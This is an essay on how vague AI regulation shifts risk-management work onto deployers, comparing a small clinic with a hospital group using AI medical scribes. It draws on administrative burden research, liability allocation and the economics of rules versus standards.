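# Who Carries AI Risk Management When Central Rules Are Vague

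## How a vague AI rule becomes someone's decision

AI risk management is the work of deciding which uses of an AI system are acceptable, what checks they need and when to stop them. Governments and professional bodies have produced a lot of law and advice on this, but much of it sets a goal without specifying what meets it. Organisations must take "reasonable care", use a tool "appropriately" or make sure their staff know enough about AI. Whoever is about to use the tool often has to decide what these requirements mean in practice. That may be a hospital, a school, a small firm or sometimes one person.

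Two lines of research in political science and public administration deal with what happens when a government leaves work for other people to do, though neither began with AI. Research on administrative burden studies the learning, compliance and psychological costs that people bear in dealing with the state. Research on policy feedback studies how an existing policy changes the people and organisations it affects, and how those changes shape later policies.

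Suppose a clinic with twelve staff and a hospital group with several thousand buy the same ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note for the doctor to sign. Both have the same duty to use it "appropriately". This wording is close to that of the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), which makes clinicians responsible for the "safe and appropriate use" of ambient scribes.

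### From provider to patient

Four parties have a stake in each note. The provider develops and sells the tool. The deployer, here the clinic or hospital group, uses it in its own work. The individual user is the doctor who reads and signs the draft, and the affected person is the patient. The EU's AI Act defines provider and deployer as legal roles. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer under the Act.

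Knowledge is badly spread along this chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them, while users know their own work but may not know the failure modes. Smaller firms often sit between the two, adapting a general model to one trade. (Reed and colleagues call these firms "deployers"; under the AI Act the deployer is the organisation that uses the system.) Companies further up the chain may not have noticed a risk, or may keep it to themselves for commercial reasons. A risk may also arise only when different companies' components are used together. For example, according to *Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), the Victorian Department of Health's advisory for public health services in the Australian state, most scribes run on another company's model,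 so even the seller may not know why its tool mixes up two drugs.

The power to change the tool or its use is divided differently. A provider can alter the tool after the sale, and the Victorian Department of Health warns that an update can add scribe functions to software a hospital already owns, without the scrutiny a purchase would bring. A deployer can refuse to buy the tool, train its staff, set rules or switch the tool off, but it usually cannot repair the model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that a deployer becomes a provider under the AI Act if it substantially modifies the system or changes its purpose. The doctor can correct a draft or leave the tool off during a delicate conversation.

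Patients can do the least about AI risk. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells clinicians to announce the tool at the start of a session and to respect a refusal. This gives patients real power to refuse, but they can hardly weigh an error rate that nobody has shown them. Outside records do not help much. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies write those filings for investors, so the figure measures what outsiders can look up in them, not what the companies know.

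### What the clinic and the hospital must each decide

The word "appropriately" leaves at least four judgements open. One is whether a more specific rule covers the tool, which is surprisingly hard to decide for scribes. In England, a product that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that also summarises it probably is, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. In Australia, scribes that help with administration generally fall outside the device rules, but the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns that a scribe that suggests a diagnosis nobody mentioned may fall under them, even if its maker never intended that function. NHS England wants buyers to assess a product's status independently of the supplier's declarations, which is a lot to ask of a practice manager, though fair to ask of a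 hospital group with a legal department.

Another question is whether the tool is accurate enough on local patients. The University of California, Davis, whose health system has a 653-bed teaching hospital, shows how a well-equipped deployer can check. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot there in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for two months and scored a sample of its drafts on a short form. The project team had developed the form with the institution's AI oversight committee. Of 356 scored drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included and 11.5% contained invented material. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that the doctor rated as a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it. These rates are rough because the doctors were volunteers judging notes of their own visits.

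Scoring a draft took a median of 38 seconds, so checking a few seems feasible for any clinic, but a small sample can easily miss rare errors. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, a doctor who scores twenty has about a one-in-three chance of finding none, and may sincerely conclude that the tool is safe. Even with an accurate error rate, hospitals can disagree about whether to use the tool. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the drafts were generally of high quality and that careful review remained imperative. Another hospital could treat the same 5.3% as a reason not to buy, and the word "appropriately" would allow either conclusion.

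The deployer must also decide what a human has to check. NHS England tells users to check every note soon enough for "a meaningful review", but largely leaves them to decide what makes a review meaningful. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across doctors, and 143 of 960 drafts were left unedited. Doctors may well have read some of those 143 drafts carefully, since two-thirds of the scored drafts had nothing wrong with them. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, also found wide variation. Among current users, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the generated documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Different products and patients may explain part of this, but many doctors seem to be following their own rules.

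The last decision is when to stop using an AI tool. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care asks clinicians to tell their organisation and the developer when the quality of summaries deteriorates, but does not set a level at which they should stop using the tool. NHS England asks deployers to ensure there is "no significant risk of inaccurate outputs", also without giving a numerical threshold.

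### Five ways for a rule to be vague

An organisation can be unsure of its duty for quite different reasons, and what it can sensibly do about it depends on the reason.

- An open standard states the duty in a general word and leaves others to work out the meaning case by case, where a rule would fix it in advance. Colorado's 2024 AI law imposed "reasonable care" on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, though the state replaced it before it took effect, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports.
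- An unclear scope leaves organisations guessing whether the duty is theirs. In July 2026 the European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.
- A technical standard may not exist yet. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the standards meant to show providers how to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and the rest were in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its updated version.
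- A law can delegate a decision without a default, so that an organisation which cannot decide has nothing to fall back on. Employers covered by the AI Act must support their staff's AI literacy, but the Act prescribes no format and no level, as the German regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*.
- A rule may keep changing. The EU moved its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports.

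One kind of vagueness can lead to another. European Parliament Research notes that the missing standards were among the reasons for moving the EU's dates. Not all of the vagueness will go away with time. A clinic can wait for a missing technical standard, at some risk, but no one is going to specify its staff training, because the legislators meant to leave that open.

The Bundesnetzagentur argues that organisations differ too much for a single approach to AI literacy to suit them all, and it is hard to see what course would serve both a bakery that writes adverts with a chatbot and a bank that scores loans. Organisations can therefore choose their own approach, but the regulator warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if harm results, and advises them to keep good records. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*,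 Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that the AI Act gives power to providers and makes supervision harder because it does not specify what counts as adequate risk mitigation.

Voluntary guidance can have the same gap. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body, published guidance that covers local validation and monitoring. They meant each hospital to apply the guidance as it sees fit for its own context, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*.

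### Who answers in each place

Here is roughly who would take each decision in the invented case.

| Question | Hospital group | Twelve-person clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Does a more specific law cover the tool? | Legal staff and a data protection officer | The practice manager, from the supplier's paperwork |
| Is it accurate enough on our patients? | An informatics team, after a pilot | A doctor who tries it for a week |
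| What must a human check? | A committee, in a written policy with training and audits | Each doctor, privately |
| When do we stop? | The same committee, from error reports | Whoever first loses patience with it |

English general practices must prepare a clinical safety case, under a clinical safety officer, before they use an AI scribe. Londonwide LMCs, which represents the city's GPs, tells practices in *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice* to read the supplier's safety documents, re-evaluate the risks and write their own assessment. Surrey and Sussex LMCs calls it "unrealistic" for every practice to appoint its own safety officer, and adds that practitioner-level training costs £475 and places are limited. Many US hospitals are small too. Nearly two-thirds have fewer than 100 beds, according to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), which expects a small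 community hospital to buy an off-the-shelf product and trust the vendor's assurances.

A central body can do some of this work itself. Australian law lets health services store patient data abroad if privacy and security standards are equivalent, which each service would have to verify. The Victorian Department of Health decided that equivalence was too hard to assure in practice, so it required all services to store the data in Australia. It wrote its minimum standard partly so that each service would not need to write its own. The services must still evaluate the product for each clinical setting and complete their own privacy assessment.

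### Deciding, paying and taking the blame

In the clinic, the same person may make a risk judgement, pay for it and answer for it, if one doctor owns the practice, works on the safety case in the evenings and signs the notes. In the hospital group, a committee decides, the institution pays for the pilot, and a doctor who may never have met the committee takes much of the blame for a bad note. The Victorian Department of Health tells clinicians that whoever signs a note "retains all responsibility" for its accuracy and completeness. A physician in the American Medical Association's *Using health AI in the exam room* puts that responsibility at "100%".

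Shared services divide responsibility in another way. NHS North East London's *AI Scribes for Primary Care* offers practices a ready-made data protection assessment to sign up to and adapt, so they don't have to draft their own. But this may not relieve them of liability. Surrey and Sussex LMCs warn their own members that the practice or the individual will be liable for an unsafe or non-compliant deployment.

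The party at fault may also not be the one that pays damages. NHS England calls liability for these products "complex and largely uncharted", and warns that a claim can fall back on the care provider when nobody else is clearly liable or when the supplier lacks sufficient cover. Contracts can also change who pays, but for discrimination claims, Colorado's replacement law voids clauses between providers and deployers that would shield a party from liability for its own violations, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

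Blame makes a system safer only if it reaches someone who can change the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end-users, and that this can undermine risk management when the people responsible lack practical control. In slides about Australia's options, Prictor notes that leaving scribes outside device regulation places obligations "almost entirely on health professionals, patients". Neither group can retrain the model. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated organisation primarily responsible but allocate responsibility along the chain according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

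None of this yet proves that vague rules do damage. The hospital group knows its patients better than any ministry does, so freedom to judge might lead it to better checks than a uniform rule would. Two questions need evidence. The first is whether people check AI systems less well when the centre leaves a risk judgement open than they would under a definite rule. The second is whether a patient's safety comes to depend on the size and wealth of the place that treats them. KFF Health News reports that some clinicians already worry that scribes will widen the divide between rich and poor institutions, but that doesn't establish that they will. The answers to the two questions could well differ. If the hospital group uses its freedom to build a better pilot and the clinic uses it to skip one, average oversight might improve while the gap in safety between their patients grows.

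## What administrative burden research predicts

Research on administrative burden gives reason to expect that the clinic will manage its AI scribe less well than the hospital group, though both have the same duty. In *Administrative Burden*, Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014) drew together studies of US social programmes and sorted the burdens on applicants into three types.

Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. In one survey, 43% of the people eligible for a US tax credit for low earners did not know about it. Compliance costs come from filling in forms, producing documents and attending interviews. Psychological costs are the stigma of joining an unpopular programme, the stress of the process and the loss of autonomy. The evidence is strongest for compliance costs, and there is rather little on whether psychological costs stop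 people from applying. Field experiments have found that reminders and help with forms can raise take-up.

An administrative burden is what a person experiences because of a rule, not the rule itself. A form that takes an accountant twenty minutes may be too hard for someone who reads poorly to complete.

### Who does the work is often a political choice

The state can do much of the work of establishing whether an applicant qualifies. US Social Security has strict rules and needs a lot of documentation, but the government collects the earnings records, so applicants don't have to reconstruct a lifetime of pay. Moynihan and colleagues argue that the way this work is split between state and individual is often deliberate. Politicians who favour a programme tend to make it easier to join, and its opponents tend to ask for more paperwork. The paper describes such changes as a form of "hidden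 politics", large policy changes made without broad debate. Few voters notice a longer form, and a government can present it as a technical fix or a precaution against fraud.

Their example is Wisconsin's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Governor Tommy Thompson, a Republican who wanted to help people move from welfare into work, introduced a short application form and put staff in clinics and schools to sign people up. Jim Doyle, a later Democratic governor, wanted to cover "all kids". His administration added online applications and, on one occasion, automatically enrolled people whom state data suggested were eligible. Scott Walker, a Republican who took office in 2011, said the programme was full of fraud and tried to bring back checks and document requirements, but the federal government blocked most of this.

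The paper uses 24 interviews and programme records, and infers that governors chose these burdens deliberately because the changes matched each governor's stated aims. This is reasonable evidence about one state, but some of the burden there looks like a miscalculation. Early in Doyle's term, Wisconsin made workers ask their employers to confirm on a form that the job offered no affordable insurance. The state expected enrolment to fall by 2 to 3%, but within a year it had fallen by 20% among children and 17.6% among parents, and the state went back to checking this itself.

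Vague AI guidance could also serve a hidden political purpose. A legislature that requires "reasonable care" can say that it has regulated AI, while hospitals and firms pay to find out what the words mean, and none of that spending appears in the state's budget. But legislators may also leave a duty open because nobody knows the right answer yet, or because users differ too much for one answer to fit them all, as the German regulator argues about AI literacy. To tell which of these happened, one would need to know which more specific versions the legislators considered and why they rejected them, since the wording of the law can't settle it.

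### Why equal requirements fall unequally

In their book *Administrative Burden*, Herd and Moynihan (2018) argue that the least advantaged people tend to face the most burdens and have the fewest resources to overcome them. Those resources include money, free time, education, good health and knowing someone who understands the system.

*Human Capital and Administrative Burden* (Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues, 2019) explains part of this through executive functioning, the mental abilities people use to plan, stay on task and catch their own mistakes. Poverty, illness and old age can all weaken these abilities while making people more likely to need help from the state, which the paper calls a "catch-22". In one study it cites, Indian sugarcane farmers did better on tests of executive functioning just after the harvest, when they had money, than just before it. The link to paperwork is still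 partly conjecture because, according to the paper, research on dealings with the state has not investigated executive functioning directly.

Some economists see hassle more favourably, arguing that an "ordeal" such as a long queue screens out people who don't much want the benefit and leaves more for those who do. Christensen and colleagues find the evidence for this mixed. For example, when the US closed some Social Security field offices, applications from eligible people fell, most sharply among those with moderately severe disabilities, less education and relatively low incomes. The closures seem to have screened people partly by their ability to cope with a harder application process.

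A similar inequality arises between organisations, because fixed work takes more time per person in a small one. Suppose that reading the rules and writing a safety case for a scribe takes 60 hours, whatever the size of the organisation. That is five hours per person in a twelve-person clinic and 72 seconds per person in a hospital group of 3,000. The real gap is smaller because the hospital group will need extra work for its many departments, but the group would have to spend 15,000 hours in total to match the clinic's five hours per person.

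The clinic may face a similar catch-22, because the practice that most needs a tool to save typing probably has the least time to evaluate it. It also cannot pass the job on. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) notes that small and medium-sized firms cannot delegate many of the tasks under the EU's AI Act to a legal department, and so treats AI use as a responsibility of management.

### The three costs in AI risk management

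Learning costs start with finding out whether a rule applies, which even experts struggle to do. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a March 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI under the AI Act's risk categories. Legislators had not yet settled the final text, so the share may be different now. Learning about vague AI rules also differs in kind from learning about benefits, because the answer may not exist yet. A caseworker can look up whether a family qualifies for Medicaid, but if nobody has decided what "appropriately" requires, a clinic can't find out by reading more.

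The compliance costs of a scribe include the pilot, the safety case, staff training and regular audits of notes. Vague guidance can make these costs look small, because the organisation partly decides how much to do. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people about the AI Act, and 47% reported spending less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the Act and EU data protection law. Most of their organisations were still early in their preparation and relied on manual checklists. The sample is too small to represent an industry, and the low hours could mean either that the work is light or that it has hardly begun.

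A vague rule could lower or raise psychological costs. Moynihan and colleagues expect people to resent forceful direction from the state, and vagueness gives doctors more room to use their own judgement. But it also leaves them unsure whether they have done enough. In the survey of 15, 80% named legal and liability risks as a main concern about non-compliance. A doctor in the hospital group can at least point to the committee's policy, but the doctor who owns the clinic can only point to a policy they wrote themselves, if they have one.

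### Four predictions that could fail

Vagueness should raise learning costs first. If a rule told both organisations to score fifty draft notes before using a scribe, they could start scoring immediately. If it told them to use the scribe appropriately, they would first have to work out how many notes were enough, so more of their effort should go into interpretation. This prediction fails if organisations under vague guidance put no more effort into working out their duties than organisations under definite rules. Recorded hours could mislead, though, because a clinic that never tries to work out its duties records no hours for doing so.

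Administrative burden research predicts that small organisations will skip checks more often than large ones, or copy them from elsewhere. Research on benefits has found that people who face too many options tend to put off the decision, accept the default or choose badly. For a clinic, the easiest default is the supplier's template. The theory is wrong on this point if clinics test AI scribes on their own patients as often as hospitals do, or write safety documents that reflect their own work just as closely.

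Administrative burden research predicts that when guidance is vague, some organisations will give up on tools that would have helped them, much as eligible families give up on benefits. This prediction would be weakened if small organisations adopted useful tools as readily under vague guidance as under clear guidance. Low adoption alone would not confirm it, since a clinic may have turned down an AI scribe because it worked poorly.

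Administrative burden research predicts that advisers and vendors will offer help where central rules are vague, and there is already some evidence of this. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 online tools that offer to tell organisations where they stand under the AI Act, and studied 12 of them. Six came from companies, and several providers also advertised paid services such as legal advice. The most popular tool had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

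Tao and colleagues ran six invented cases through eight of the checkers and analysed the 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Of 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", only 52 gave the user an actual step to take. Ten of the 12 checkers covered the Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, but only four or five covered each duty in areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The paper warns of a "false sense of compliance". A small firm could easily learn how its system is classified but not what to do next.

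The centre can compete with these advisers by offering its own help. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes the help that the AI Act prescribes for small firms, including standard templates, channels for questions and priority access to sandboxes, where firms can try out systems under a regulator's supervision. The European Commission has opened a service desk and published a compliance checker. The checker was among the strongest overall in the study by Tao and colleagues, yet 83% of the sentences in its reports contained a hedge. Some of this hedging is appropriate because the answer depends on facts the checker doesn't have, but it is also hard for an official tool to be more definite than the law it explains.

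Advisers can also benefit from keeping rules complicated. Herd and Moynihan report that the US tax authority already has enough data to calculate the tax owed by an estimated 40% of taxpayers. When the Obama administration pushed to let these people skip the usual return, Intuit, which sells the tax software TurboTax, spent heavily to oppose it, including $13 million on federal lobbying. Companies that sell AI compliance advice would have a similar reason to dislike a short, clear rule, though this alone doesn't show that they lobby against one. The prediction about advisers would be wrong if small organisations mostly got their answers from regulators or worked them out themselves.

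### Do organisations behave like claimants?

Moynihan and colleagues count regulated businesses among those who bear compliance costs, but only in a single sentence, and they take nearly all their evidence from individuals. Johnson (2022), in *Burdens Are Everybody's Business*, notes that researchers have neglected burdens on organisations. Using data from 40 countries, Johnson found that burdens suppress entrepreneurial activity, though strongly motivated entrepreneurs seem to cope better. This suggests that the idea applies to business in general terms, but a comparison of countries is little help in predicting which safety checks a firm will drop.

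Small firms may not always pay more to comply. The Cato Institute (2024), a US think tank that favours limited government, studied what firms spend on compliance. Its results fit the idea that large firms save money by giving the work to specialists. But it also found that many US rules are lighter for small businesses, a practice called regulatory tiering. If AI rules did the same, the clinic might have less to do than the hospital group. However, the duty to use a scribe "appropriately" has no lighter version for a practice with twelve staff. The study also counted only wages and equipment, and did not separately measure the fixed cost of learning the rules, which vagueness should raise.

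The prediction about advisers has better support. According to The Regulatory Review's *Heuristics and Small Business Response to Regulation* (2020), business owners in a survey often first heard about regulations from business or advocacy groups, then turned to online forums or others in their industry for more information. Some based their view of regulation on a single fine, whether their own or someone else's. So the clinic may get its idea of what the rules require from a nearby practice, which could be cheaper than a consultant but no more accurate.

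Size and money may not be enough either. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in industry who work on making AI fair, safe or accountable. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, but many practitioners still lacked training, expertise and support from their organisations, and the available tools often did not fit their products. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from vague rules.

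The biggest difference between claimants and organisations is that an organisation may still get what it wants after giving up on the process. A family that abandons its Medicaid application goes without the insurance, but a clinic that abandons its safety case may switch the scribe on anyway if nobody checks. This makes the prediction about abandoned tools weaker than it first appears, and the one about skipped checks stronger. In the studies of benefits, the loss usually falls on the applicant or the applicant's family, whereas the clinic can save itself the work and pass the risk to its patients.

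For the same reason, less burden is not always better. Moynihan and colleagues distinguish burden from "red tape", a term researchers reserve for rules without a legitimate purpose. The OECD notes that, in regulation generally, businesses may want lower costs where consumers want protection, and elected officials have to judge between them. The time a doctor spends checking a draft note for invented symptoms is a compliance cost, but it also protects the patient. If a reform were judged only by hours saved, removing that check would count as a success even though the patient lost the protection.

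Learning costs are harder to judge. Patients gain little directly when the clinic spends a day finding out whether its scribe is legally a medical device, but working out which errors would be dangerous for them is already risk management. A definite rule would spare the clinic the legal question, and it might also lead the clinic to skip the work on errors.

### AI that reads the rules

These predictions may be going out of date, because AI can now read regulations and draft documents for anyone who asks. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) matches the abilities of AI agents to each of the three costs. Agents can explain complex rules in plain language, fill in forms, gather supporting documents and deal with rejections and follow-up calls. The paper collects 84 cases in which officials or other reputable sources link AI to a surge in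 requests to government services. For example, some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan caution that their data cannot prove AI caused the surges. In nearly all of the 84 cases, a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest, but even that suggests drafting now takes much less effort.

The evidence on small firms is more direct. In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions about the AI Act to ordinary ChatGPT and to a version they had built for small firms. An AI regulation lawyer judged 70 of ChatGPT's answers fully in line with the expected answer, 30 partly in line and none wrong. The small-firm version scored 71, 27 and 2, so building it made almost no difference to accuracy. A firm that can't afford to ask a lawyer its first hundred questions can now get usable answers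 for very little money. The test used GPT-5, and newer models probably do better.

This seriously challenges the prediction about learning costs, at least where the answer can be found in a text. But the answers that fell short were mostly correct in general and missed nuances, practical steps or the duties of a particular party, which are what the clinic needs. An AI model that helped with a first round of marking passed 83 of ChatGPT's answers, while the lawyer passed 70, so a firm that asks one AI to check another's advice may get an overly favourable result. The test also measured only the quality of the answers, not what firms did with them.

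Whether users can spot a chatbot's mistakes also matters. Tao and colleagues describe a chatbot that wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to "high-risk" after the user objected. That correction depended on the user knowing enough to object. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten people who had applied for US food benefits and let them try a chatbot loaded with the official policy manual. Participants expected that such a tool could ease existing burdens, partly because they would feel less watched than by a caseworker. But the study also found new burdens, tied to deciding how far to trust the chatbot. Interviews with ten people can only suggest what these new burdens might be, and a clinic manager is in a different position from someone applying for food benefits.

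AI helps least with the parts of the job that go beyond reading. It can tell the clinic what the guidance contains and suggest a way to test the scribe, but someone must still compare the drafts with what patients actually said, decide how many errors are too many, and answer for the decision if it goes wrong. If the central rules don't set an acceptable error rate, a language model can propose one, but it will have no more authority than a number the practice manager made up.

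Easier drafting may also make skipped checks harder to see. A copied template used to be easy to spot when it named the wrong hospital. Now AI can write a clinic a fluent safety case with its own name and services in it within minutes, whether or not anyone has scored a single note. Regulators would then receive more documents but learn less from each. Schmitz and colleagues find that the quickest ways for governments to limit a surge in requests, such as fees, often make access less equal. A flat fee for every AI safety document would barely affect the hospital group but would offset some of the clinic's savings from using AI.

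## When it is cheaper for the centre to decide

If ten thousand clinics each work out how many draft notes to check before they trust an AI scribe, most of them are solving the same problem. A ministry could solve it once and publish the answer. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) offers a way to tell when that would be worthwhile.

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by timing, since a court or regulator settles what a standard requires only after someone has acted. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), which applies Kaplow's analysis to copyright and AI training, gives the example of a speed limit. To set a limit of 55 miles per hour, officials have to study the road in advance. If the law only requires a "reasonable speed", they can skip the study, but every driver has to estimate what is reasonable, and a judge may have to estimate it again after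 a crash.

A rule therefore usually costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. The centre pays to write the law once, while everyone who has to follow it pays to apply it, so the case for a rule grows with the number of people it covers. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can find that out cheaply. A court could interpret "appropriately" wisely and still protect few patients, because the clinics had to set up their checks without knowing what the court would decide.

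The level of detail is a separate choice. One rule could require fifty scored notes from everyone, and another could require more from clinics that often work through interpreters. The first would work poorly in many places, but that is as much a reason to write a better rule as to have none.

### A condition with invented numbers

A simplified version of the comparison fits on one line. It is cheaper for the centre to write a rule when

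F + n·m < n·(s − r)

F is the cost of writing the rule, and n is the number of deployers it covers. Each deployer would spend s on interpreting a standard but only r on following a rule, so the rule saves each of them s − r. The average loss when a rule fits a local case badly is m. Such a rule may require a useless check or fail to cover a danger that someone on the spot would have caught.

Suppose the rule costs €1 million to write and covers 10,000 deployers. Each would spend €20,000 interpreting a standard or €2,000 following the rule, so the rule saves them €180 million. If m is €5,000, the left side of the condition is €51 million, and the centre should write the rule. If m is €19,000, the left side is €191 million, and letting each deployer judge for itself is cheaper.

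Writing the rule costs €1 million, or €100 each for 10,000 deployers, so whether the rule is cheaper depends almost entirely on m. It is cheaper as long as m stays below €17,900. The writing cost matters more when fewer deployers share it. With m at €5,000, a rule needs at least 77 deployers to pay for itself, so a special rule for a tool that only thirty hospitals use would cost more than it saves.

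How badly a central rule would fit local cases, m, is also the hardest number to find. A ministry can count deployers and ask what they spend on legal advice, but to estimate m it has to know how local cases differ, and if it knew that, it could write a better rule.

The condition also favours standards too much in two ways. First, it omits the cost of mistakes by deployers, who may spend €20,000 on interpretation and still get the answer wrong. Even with m at €19,000, the rule would be cheaper if such mistakes cost more than €1,100 per deployer on average. Second, it does not account for deployers that never do the work. If 7,000 of the 10,000 ignored the standard, spending on interpretation would fall from €200 million to €60 million. With m at €5,000, the total cost of writing the rule, following it and bearing its poor fit would be €71 million, so the standard would look cheaper. But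 this comparison leaves out any harm to the patients of those 7,000 deployers that the missing work could have prevented.

Cheap AI advice weakens the case for a rule. If a language model cut the cost of interpreting the standard from €20,000 to less than €7,100 and nothing else changed, the rule would cost more than the standard even with m at €5,000. This assumes that the cheaper interpretation is as good as the expensive one.

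### The same €20,000

The totals don't show how the burden varies with the size of the business. Spending €20,000 on interpretation uses 10% of the income of a practice with a turnover of €200,000, but only 0.01% of the income of a hospital group with a turnover of €200 million. A rule that costs €2,000 to follow would use 1% of the practice's income and 0.001% of the group's. The practice's share is still a thousand times larger, but a business can afford 1% much more easily than 10%.

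A government could therefore reasonably prefer a rule that costs more overall. With m at €19,000, the rule costs €11 million more, or €1,100 per deployer. That might be acceptable if it relieves small practices of an expense that could keep them from using the tool at all. Much depends on which deployers the rule fits badly. If officials draft it with large hospitals in mind, it may require a three-doctor practice to have a committee, and the practice could lose more from the bad fit than it saved on interpretation.

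The OECD's *Smart Regulations, Strong Business* describes an "SME test" that governments can apply before a law passes. Officials find out whether a proposal affects small and medium-sized firms, consult them, compare their costs with those of large firms and consider remedies such as exemptions or longer deadlines. The test suits definite requirements but is hard to apply to a duty of "reasonable care", because nobody can measure the cost of complying until someone decides what the duty requires. A vague law may therefore pass the test because its costs are unknown.

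### Too careful or not careful enough

Uncertainty is costly to resolve, and it also affects how careful deployers are, because they often have to act on a guess before anyone resolves it. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models businesses that care only about expected profit and finds that the same uncertainty can make a business either too careful or not careful enough.

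Suppose a clinic can check its scribe's notes lightly, thoroughly or exhaustively. If something goes wrong and a court finds the checks inadequate, the clinic pays for the whole harm. Under weak enforcement, its chance of having to pay is 20% with light checks, 10% with thorough ones and 5% with exhaustive ones. Under strict enforcement, the chances are 90%, 60% and 20%. The last two columns add the cost of checking to the damages the clinic can expect to pay.

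| Checks | Cost of checking | Expected harm to patients | Clinic's expected cost, weak enforcement | Clinic's expected cost, strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | €0 | €50,000 | €10,000 | €45,000 |
| Thorough | €10,000 | €30,000 | €13,000 | €28,000 |
| Exhaustive | €20,000 | €25,000 | €21,250 | €25,000 |

Thorough checking has the lowest total cost for the clinic and patients together, with checking and harm adding up to €40,000, compared with €50,000 for light checks and €45,000 for exhaustive ones. A clinic that considers only its own costs never chooses thorough checking. It checks lightly under weak enforcement, but under strict enforcement it checks exhaustively, spending another €10,000 to prevent €5,000 of harm because the extra checks make it much less likely to lose in court.

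Calfee and Craswell express this as a comparison between two quantities. Let h be the expected harm at the best level of risk and p the chance that the business has to pay for it. Let h′ and p′ be the amounts by which harm and that chance rise if the business takes slightly more risk. The business will take too much risk if

(1 − p)·h′ > p′·h

and too little if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is the part of the extra harm that the business expects to escape paying for. The right side is the added chance of having to pay for everything.

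The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on how courts calculate damages. If they charge a business only for the harm beyond what a careful business would have caused, uncertainty can only make businesses less careful. Calfee and Craswell also show that even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient, businesses may still not take the best level of care. When every accident costs the same and courts charge for the whole harm, too little care is most likely where the best level of risk is close to zero. That is worrying for medicine, where good checking should leave very few dangerous errors.

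Fear of large losses makes people more cautious. A doctor whose savings depend on one practice probably fears them more than a hospital group with a legal budget does, but may also expect fewer inspections. So one small clinic might give up a useful AI scribe while another uses it with hardly any checks, and both could be responding sensibly to the same vague rule.

The paper presents a mathematical model without data, and all the businesses in the model have identical costs and benefits. It shows that vague duties can lead to too much care or too little, but not which mistake is more common among people who use AI.

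Large companies often dislike vagueness too, even though they can afford the lawyers. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that greater uncertainty can leave a firm worse off even when the firm barely changes how careful it is, because a regulator becomes more likely to object. They are not surprised that well-advised corporations lobby for clearer standards and accept less favourable rules in return. This counts against the idea that vague AI law simply suits the powerful. Corporations are still better placed to ask a regulator to clarify a standard than a twelve-person clinic, which rarely has anyone available to do it.

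### What someone on the spot knows

The case for local judgement starts with m. A scribe that drops one sentence from a note may do no damage after a routine skin check and a lot after a change in chemotherapy. Unlike the ministry, the doctor can see which situation this is. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more generally against laws written specially for AI. He contends that legislatures and agencies can't gather the "vast, localized, dynamic information" that detailed decisions need, and that when they act early they may lock in early designs and protect the companies that already dominate the market. He would leave most problems to the general law of harm, contract and fraud, which judges develop case by case.

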